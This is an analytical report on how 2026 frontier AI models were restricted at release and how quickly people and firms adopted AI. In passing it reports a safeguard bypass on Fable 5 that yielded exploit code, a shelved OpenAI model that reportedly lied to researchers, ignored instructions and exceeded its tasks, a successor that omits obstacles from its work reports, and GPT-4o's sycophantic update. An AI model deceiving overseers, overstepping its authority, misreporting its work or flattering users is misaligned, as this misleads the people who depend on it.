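| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 0 | None for access, but tighter limits on cyber tasks |

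GPT-5 reached free users on its first day. Mythos Preview went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, and Fable 5 reached the public about two months later.

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol to the American government before launch and, at the government's request, first released it to a small group of partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20 partners, all approved by the government. OpenAI objected to making this process the norm, saying it keeps the best tools from users, companies and people who defend computer systems. Quartz (2026) reports that the general release began on 9 July, after the Trump administration approved it.

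GPT-6 Astra's release was shorter but less orderly. It went first to organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, which annoyed subscribers who were paying up to $200 a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, and the company gave paying users an extra reset of their usage limit for each day they waited, according to Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout*. Business customers and subscribers to the more expensive plans got access on 4 September, according to Hall's (2026) *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. By the next day OpenAI had opened it to all the main paid plans, according to the Chinese news report *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (凤凰网, 2026).

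Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to organisations vetted through its Fairwind programme, which Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* describes as a scheme for selected cybersecurity partners. Google released the model more widely on 13 October. It titled its announcement "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone", but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* points out that free users still could not use it.

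Counting from the announcement understates the delay, because the developer chooses when to announce. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. Developers seldom publish the date they finish training a model, so outsiders cannot measure the full delay.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

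On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the American government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals both abroad and inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. American export law has long treated the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

An order aimed at foreigners also cut off American customers. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

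The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order withheld only abilities that people could get elsewhere. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models it tested, so others who know the method can check the claim.

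Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. However, it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that his department could reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

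As the episode shows, a developer that serves the world from central copies can reach users in many countries within minutes, and an order to that one company can cut them all off just as fast.

### One model, two levels of access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic can therefore sell most of the model's abilities to the public and reserve the most dangerous ones for vetted partners, without training a second model from scratch.

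Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting that more legitimate users would get refusals.

OpenAI did something similar with Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the public version refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. On 5 November, 63 days after Astra's launch, it released a specialised version for vulnerability research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches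 GPT-6 Cyber*).

In cybersecurity, GPT-6.2 Astra widened the gap between what a model can do and what the public may do with it. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran arbitrary code in 53.5 percent of attempts, up from 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). But OpenAI acknowledges that tighter default limits make the new model less useful than the old one, even for permitted cybersecurity tasks.

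### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authority and at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

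Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released on 17 November, and subscribers to most paid plans could use it that day. Infobae reports that it is the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's High threshold for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. Before allowing wider internal use, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and built a central system that can stop the model's tasks.

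OpenAI's safety document records that the new model leaves out obstacles more often when it reports on its work, and that in early tests it resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses and is investigating the omissions. They resemble one of the reasons OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't easily tell why the new model passed and GPT-6.1 failed. The new model may have been much better at staying within its authority, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to release something, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

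### Limits by country

When a developer announces that a model is available "globally", the model is available in the countries on the developer's list. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish such lists, which leave out China and Russia. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused service to companies that are more than half owned by firms from excluded countries, wherever those companies operate.

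China also restricts access. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must register its algorithms and pass a security assessment if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can order technical measures against foreign services that do not comply. An American developer that decided to offer its model in China would still need approval from Chinese regulators to lawfully serve the public there.

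The European Union lets developers release models without prior approval, but it can intervene afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

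In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days with an advanced model before trusted partners receive it. If the government had the full 30 days and the developer then ran a 13-day preview, the length of GPT-5.6 Sol's, paying customers would wait 43 days. Developers may still find it hard to refuse to take part after the suspension of Fable 5.

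Since October 2022, companies have needed a US export licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, although the government has changed the exact limits several times. These controls reduce the number of copies of a model that people in China can run and make it harder for Chinese developers to train a rival, but they do not stop anyone from copying a model's weights. The June order against Fable 5 used export controls more directly, because it applied to the model itself.

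### Limits by price and usage

Paid plans limit how much subscribers can use a new model. When Fable 5 returned, many subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, then had to buy credits. The $20 ChatGPT plan includes limited use of Astra, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*, and users can buy more.

Such caps are understandable given what the models cost to run. On Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $4.00 per task and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol costs $1.01, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). At those prices, $20 a month would pay for five Astra tasks or about 20 Sol tasks.

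Free users' access to new models has worsened since GPT-5. They never received GPT-5.6 Sol, and got the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna about a month after Sol launched. This fits Ord's expectation that expensive inference would make access less equal. Access to faster service is also unequal. In November, OpenAI offered its fastest mode for GPT-6.2 Astra only on a $500-a-month plan.

Prices can also fall quickly. In September, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Ten weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 and $40. Google introduced Argon at $2 and $10, later rising to $4 and $20. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would have cost $20 with GPT-6 Astra, $16 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $4 with Argon at its introductory price. This competition widens access among paying users, though none of these models is free.

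### Weights that no one can recall

Every restriction described so far depends on the developer, or a cloud company working with it, running the model. Whichever company runs it can check accounts, add a classifier, withdraw a faulty update or switch the model off. Once a developer has published the weights, it can do none of this to copies that other people have downloaded. The European Commission could order a company to stop distributing the weights, but the order would not delete those copies. Users can also train a downloaded model further to remove its refusals.

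Epoch AI estimates that open models, those with downloadable weights, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Restricting a closed model therefore tends to delay wide access to its level of ability by months rather than years, as long as other developers keep publishing their weights. The estimate is an average for general ability, so the lag in a field such as cybersecurity could be longer or shorter.

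The Fable 5 case shows how this can weaken a restriction. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the disputed demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Its developer, Moonshot, has published the weights of other Kimi models. Shutting down Fable 5 could not stop people from reproducing the demonstration if they had a model capable of it on their own machines.

A home computer has far too little memory to run a downloaded model as large as Kimi K3, so most people will use models of that size through a hosting company, which a government can regulate. Open weights are therefore most useful to organisations with their own chips, and export controls on chips still affect how widely those organisations can use the models.

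### Does the delay come from engineering or from choice?

Some delays are technical. OpenAI limited a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers while it added capacity, and a wider chip shortage has made such limits more common. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services before it returned to the cloud platforms. Safeguards also use chips. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with outside tools and says this takes a significant amount of computation.

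These problems do not explain the longest waits in the table. For the strongest models of 2026, the delay after announcement came mainly from decisions about risk, and much of the engineering was done to satisfy those decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol was running for its partners before its general release, which followed the government's approval. Argon was also in use for two weeks before ordinary customers could buy it. Engineers needed time to build Fable 5's new classifier, but they were building it because the government had objected.

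More capable models have not consistently taken longer to reach paying users. GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, took 13 days. GPT-6 Astra, which crossed the threshold, took about two days, and the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra had no wait. These are only a few releases, and the pattern might be different if the weeks of testing before each announcement were counted.

Restrictions on particular abilities have grown. GPT-5 launched without a separate group of vetted users for its cyber functions, but Anthropic and OpenAI now reserve their models' cyber functions for approved organisations. A customer can use GPT-6.2 Astra for law, finance and ordinary programming on the day of its release, but may wait months for permission to use all its cybersecurity functions.

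## How quickly people and firms take AI up

A developer can make a new model available to millions of subscribers in a day, but the model changes nothing in their work until they use it. Economists call the spread of actual use through people, firms and countries diffusion. Surveys can measure it at four points:

- Access: a person or firm could use AI if they chose to.
- Trial: they have used it at least once.
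- Regular use: they use it often enough to affect how much they get done.
- Reorganisation: they have changed jobs, procedures or products to suit it.

Small American businesses are far more likely to have tried AI than to depend on it. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 88 percent had used it, 74 percent used it at least occasionally and 44 percent used it frequently. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 businesses from its entrepreneurship programme in August 2026, and 86 percent used AI. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), only 18 percent of those users, or about 15 percent of the whole group, had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for a bank's business programme are probably keener on AI than most, so the Goldman Sachs figures may be too high for small businesses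 in general.

People can gain access to AI without choosing to. OpenAI provides agents called "dots" that act without waiting for a request, and turns them on by default for large corporate customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Employees at these firms have an agent available even if nobody there has thought of a use for it.

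### The latest figures

OpenAI publishes ChatGPT's weekly user numbers, and IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists its announcements by date. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey Americans aged 18 to 64. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) and *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* give their figures for use of any kind, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* has their latest figures for use at work. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the Census Bureau's results for firms. The last two rows come from a McKinsey survey of organisations in many industries, which Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026*.

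| What the figure counts | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| People who use ChatGPT in a week | 100 million (November 2023) | 1.2 billion (September 2026) |
| American adults who use generative AI | 45% (late 2024) | 54.6% (2025) |
| American workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| American work hours in which it helps | 4.1% (2024) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
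| American firms that use AI in any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (1 November 2026) |
| Large firms scaling up AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| Respondents who report any effect of AI on earnings | About 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) |

Every figure in the table rose except the last, the share of respondents who report an effect on earnings. The figures for agents and earnings come from the same survey, so a difference in sampling cannot explain why one rose and the other did not.

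### What a billion users means

The common claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months comes from the bank UBS's estimate of monthly users in January 2023. OpenAI's own count of weekly users reached 100 million in November 2023. It then doubled to 200 million in nine months, to 400 million in another six and to 800 million in another eight. Between October 2025 and September 2026 it grew by half, to 1.2 billion. OpenAI says about 200 million of those 400 million new users arrived in two months, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

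A weekly ChatGPT user may have asked only one question that week. Slightly more than 100 million people, about 8 percent of weekly users, pay for ChatGPT through consumer or business plans. Mediasat also reports that Anthropic had about 40 million customers when it went public, and revenue of $17 billion in its latest quarter, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. Anthropic therefore took in around $425 per customer in three months, while OpenAI took in around $8 per weekly user. Some of Anthropic's customers are companies with many staff, which inflates its revenue per customer, but the number of users is still a poor guide to how much paid work AI does.

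### Hours of work

Hours of use are a better guide to adoption. If people who use AI at work have the same working week as everyone else, the latest figures imply that they use it for about 16 percent of their working time, or nearly six and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Workers who use AI estimate that it saves them a little over two hours a week each, which adds up to 2.2 percent of all American work hours, up from 1.6 percent in 2024. These estimates are guesses, and an employer gains only if workers put the saved time to use.

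*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that in 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses generative AI. The same is true of 40 percent of individual job tasks. In most of these occupations and tasks, though, fewer than half of the workers use it. Measures of how well AI suits a worker's tasks explain only about half of the variation in use, because some people use it much more than colleagues who do similar work.

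Workers in most occupations have found something for AI to do, which is good evidence that its abilities are broad. This doesn't show that AI can do those occupations' work unaided, because workers choose which tasks to hand over and can discard bad results.

### Two series for American firms

The Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in "any of its business functions". A restaurant that used AI only to write job adverts could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

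*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) plots answers to the old and new survey questions separately. Under the old question, AI use rose from 3–5 percent in late 2023 to 7–13 percent in September 2025, depending on firm size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure was around 12 percent in September 2025 under the old question and around 30 percent the following February under the new one. Joining the two series would show a dramatic rise that came largely from the new wording.

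Under the broader question, AI use among all firms rose by about seven percentage points in eleven months, to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. The Bureau then changed the wording again because of an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The first two results with the new wording were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the change of name seems to have had little effect on the answers.

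Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. By October, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine. Firms that use AI therefore employ a larger share of workers than their number suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. Some of those workers may not have used AI themselves, since a firm counts as a user even if only one department does.

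Firms' use of AI is growing steadily, at about the pace they expect. A Federal Reserve note (2026) reports that about 9 percent of firms planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and about the same share were using it at the end of June. More than 20 percent expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and 21.7 percent did by late June. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December to early May, between 20 and 23 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months. Actual use in November was slightly above that range.

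### Agents spread faster than profits

Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents say their organisations regularly use AI, more than three times the Census figure. Much of the difference comes from who was surveyed. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, whereas the Census Bureau's sample represents all American employers, including those with one or two staff.

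In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations scaling up agents rose quickly over the past year to 40 percent, while the share of smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. These figures count any organisation that is scaling agents in at least one business function, so they don't show that 40 percent of large firms have reorganised around agents. The most common function was IT, where 12 percent of the whole sample were scaling agents.

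Tinkoff and colleagues also find that 80 percent of respondents believe AI has improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent attribute any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to it. One reason could be that a firm's earnings rise only if it sells more or spends less, and a manager who writes reports in half the time still draws the same salary. About 20 percent of respondents also say operating costs, including the price of tokens, have limited their use of AI.

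About 6 percent of respondents credit AI with at least 5 percent of earnings and call its effect significant. Their organisations tend to redesign workflows around AI instead of adding it to existing ones. Factories similarly gained most from electric motors after their owners changed the layout. However, the link between redesign and earnings is only a correlation, and well-managed companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money.

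The unchanged 37 percent is also a crude measure, because a company whose gain from AI rose from 1 to 4 percent of earnings would have answered yes both times. Still, the share of high performers hasn't grown either. Expectations have exceeded results for jobs as well. About twice as many respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their workforce as reported a reduction a year later.

### Differences between countries

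The same model becomes available in most countries at about the same time, except where developers or governments block access. Differences in use between the countries that have access must therefore come mainly from their people, firms and infrastructure.

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds large gaps in AI adoption between the United States and Europe, and between European countries. Differences in the mix of workers and firms explain an important part of these gaps. Adoption is also higher where firms encourage staff to use AI, and it is closely correlated with how firms manage their personnel. This suggests that a manager's attitude can matter a good deal even when the software is the same.

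Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that the United States is ahead of Europe in AI adoption when researchers survey workers, but behind when they survey firms. International comparisons are reliable only if researchers ask the same kind of respondent the same question in every country.

Records of actual behaviour avoid that problem. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, uses a classifier to detect AI-written code in more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 programmers. It estimates that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, and that the American lead over other countries was shrinking. But the sample consists of programmers who share code on GitHub, so it cannot show how AI use is spreading in hospitals or shops.

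The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is wide and may be growing. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in January 2026 that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14.1 percent in the Global South. Both shares had risen over six months, but the North's had risen more. McAfee's argument that people can use AI on devices they already own is weakest in countries where many people have no computer or reliable internet connection.

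### Faster than electricity?

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the delay was shorter for newer technologies. David's account of electricity fits this pattern. AI seems to have spread many times faster.

Comparisons like this depend heavily on the starting date. Comin and Hobijn count from invention. The mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s, so by their method AI took some 80 years to reach most workplaces. Bick and colleagues count from the first mass-market product, and find that generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the personal computer, and faster than computers or the internet when they include use at home. Which product counts as the first is also debatable. GitHub launched Copilot, its AI coding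 assistant, five months before ChatGPT. Dating the personal computer from the Altair kit of 1975 instead of the IBM PC of 1981 makes its spread look six years slower.

Comparisons of adoption speed also depend on how adoption is measured. In 1899, 18 years after Edison's first generating stations, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in American factories. The share of work hours in which people use AI is closer to this measure than the share of firms that use it (25 percent), which counts a firm however little AI it uses. The share of work hours reached 6.3 percent about three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, which would make AI's early spread roughly five times faster than the electric motor's. This comparison may overstate AI's spread, because a worker still does much of the work in an hour when AI helps, whereas a motor did all the driving for its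 machine.

Price also affects the comparison. A personal computer was a major purchase in the 1980s, while ChatGPT has a free version. People will try a free service just out of curiosity, so ChatGPT's early user growth is weaker evidence that people find it valuable.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known argument that AI will take decades to transform the economy. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, with large effects that arrive gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow from an older theory of how innovations spread and divide the process into invention, application and diffusion. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, split diffusion in two and give an example for each stage:

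1. Invention: researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
2. Application: companies turn the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. Early adoption: people learn to use the products, for instance to create simple apps of their own.
4. Adaptation: organisations, laws and habits change to take advantage of them. The example is software personalised to an extreme degree.

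The speed of each stage depends on something different. Researchers need time for experiments. Product developers need time to make a product reliable, and they discover many of its faults only when people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The speed of early adoption depends on how fast people learn, and the speed of adaptation depends on how fast many people can agree to change something together. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks of the delay.

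Faster invention may not shorten the whole process much. Suppose the four stages take one, two, three and ten years. If AI cut the first two to nothing, the total would fall only from 16 years to 13. In reality the stages overlap, and firms can begin to reorganise while the products are still improving, but the slowest stage still largely determines the total time.

The essay also places AI on a "ladder of generality". The lowest rung is a machine built for one purpose. Higher rungs include computers that store programs, machine learning, models pretrained on broad data, and models that follow instructions. Each step up reduces the effort people need to get a computer to do a new task.

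A more general model shortens the application stage, because a company has less to build for each new use. It has much less effect on the last two stages. For example, a hospital that can get a diagnostic assistant in a day still has to decide who is liable for its mistakes.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered common misreadings in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They do not mean that AI is trivial or that its effects are predictable, and they note that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers. They also do not expect AI progress to stall, and their case for slow effects would be the same if models kept improving rapidly. They found it odd that their essay on AI as normal technology gained readers because GPT-5 disappointed many people.

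They also object to treating deployment as diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 then began switching to such a model automatically, and use rose sharply. This supports their distinction between access and use, but it also shows that a product change can remove the need for users to learn something, and do so for everyone at once.

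They call the familiar chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users misleading because it compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until one's friends join, and with Netflix, which required a subscription. They add that two months is too short for people to change how they work. These objections are fair, but their remark that growth later slowed sharply has held up less well, because weekly users rose from 200 million to 800 million in the 14 months after August 2024.

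The share of doctors who use AI is also less alarming than it sounds. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but this included software that transcribes their notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year before. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not slowing it down. In law and scientific research, faster work may simply intensify competition, as when both sides in a lawsuit can file twice as many documents and neither is better off.

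They concede that AI differs from earlier technologies in one way. People used to get new technology gradually, as prices fell, and had time to become familiar with it. With AI, everyone has to decide whether to use each new ability as soon as it appears. They think this makes AI seem to spread much faster than earlier technologies did, and has probably sped up its spread slightly.

### The main replies

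Narayanan and Kapoor contrast their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which self-improving AI transforms the world within a few years. Alexander considers self-improvement the central question. Narayanan and Kapoor think it matters less, because a better design does not remove external obstacles such as regulation. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. They also point to a forecast Kokotajlo made in 2021, which was very accurate about the technology but, as he has acknowledged, much less accurate about its effects on society. A single forecast is weak evidence, but it fits their claim that technology and its social effects can move at different speeds.

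Not all the replies address the argument. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests that the original is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be right, but the reasons for its popularity don't affect how fast firms change.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that some businesses will take years to adopt AI, but he doubts that this will delay its effects for long. He argues that new companies will help established ones adopt it and, if that fails, may take the established companies' customers. A new firm has no old procedures to replace, much as a new factory could be built around electric motors from the start.

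The figures so far only partly support this claim about new firms. Large firms use AI more than small ones and are taking up agents faster, though firm size is an imperfect test because many small firms are old. Established companies are also doing some of the displacing. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents say their organisations have decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. New firms also face some of the same obstacles as old ones. For example, a start-up that offers legal advice needs licensed lawyers and has to wait for the same courts.

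Patel argued in December 2025 that if AI systems were really like human workers, firms would take them on more readily than they hire people. An AI worker could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes, and learn what the company's other AI workers already know. An employer can't be sure how good a new hire will be, whereas a new copy of a tested model is as good as the last one. Patel concludes that slow adoption is mainly a sign that the models still lack important abilities.

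The two explanations lead to different predictions about work that needs no reorganisation, such as making an animated advertisement, which a client can buy from an AI system as easily as from a freelancer. Yet in July 2026 the best agent could satisfactorily complete only 15.8 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. For this kind of work, Patel seems right that ability is the main limit. In hospitals and courts, the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would remain even if the models had every ability Patel asks for.

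### One company's attempt to double its output

Software development is the best place to test both sides, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

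The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself had little effect. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and most of the later gain came as the developer used it more.

He and colleagues' main estimate of AI's own effect is smaller, at 1.46 times. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted changes shared by all developers in the same month. This removes the effects of holidays or a general push for speed, but may also remove some of the benefit of better models that everybody received at the same time. Two other methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods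 understate an effect that grows over time.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewing the code became the new difficulty. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not have to undo changes at a higher rate, but that rate would not capture code that works today and is hard to maintain later. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

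This case gives both sides some support. People had to learn, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and the company had to change how it reviewed code, but it did so in ten months rather than decades. The gain was about 44 percent in collections of code started since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. That fits Amodei's view that newcomers have an advantage, although the newer code also used more modern technology.

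The company was keen on AI and did not limit how much its developers could spend on the tools, so He and colleagues regard the result as closer to an upper bound than an average. Earlier studies of AI coding tools found effects ranging from large gains on isolated tasks to a 19 percent slowdown among experienced open-source developers.

### From code to finished software

After a pull request is merged, more steps remain before the product is finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the effect of AI through these later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matches each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

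| Activity | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but projects rose by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests doubled, and nobody measured how much more its customers received.

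Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both have equal weight, the output of a step is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the work arriving from the previous step and H is human effort. The exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. With X and H both at 1, output is 1. Doubling X alone raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited supply of X raises it only to 1.26. Doubling both raises it to 2. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the gain from X alone has a ceiling with any weights.

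The limit holds only as long as people have to do the later step. The company that He and colleagues studied partly avoided it by having AI do most of the reviewing. Demirer and colleagues find that newer agents help with later steps as well as with writing code, whereas autocomplete helped only with the writing. The limit could therefore rise as models improve, provided firms are willing to rely on them without a human check.

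New software may not find users. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and by less in Google Play. But total use of new applications in their first three months has not increased in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, and a growing share of new applications has almost no users. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use, where some of the largest gains could be.

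## Effects of the same model being used everywhere at once

A model that is both versatile and quick to copy can bring the same fault to patients, programmers and lawyers in dozens of countries within a day or two. Its strengths and any repairs to it spread the same way. A faulty program that does only one job causes trouble in one field, and if a versatile system spread as slowly as electric motors did in factories, later buyers could learn from earlier ones. Slow adoption limits how much AI changes people's work, but it does not protect those who already use a model from its faults.

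### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines this fault, called sycophancy, as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. The flattery was not the worst of it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company gives these dates:

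- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began releasing the update.
- Friday 25 April: it completed the release.
- Sunday 27 April: it was clear to OpenAI that the model was behaving badly. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Neither post says how many of them encountered the faulty version, and some weekly users would not have opened ChatGPT on those days.

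The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward, during reinforcement learning, for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

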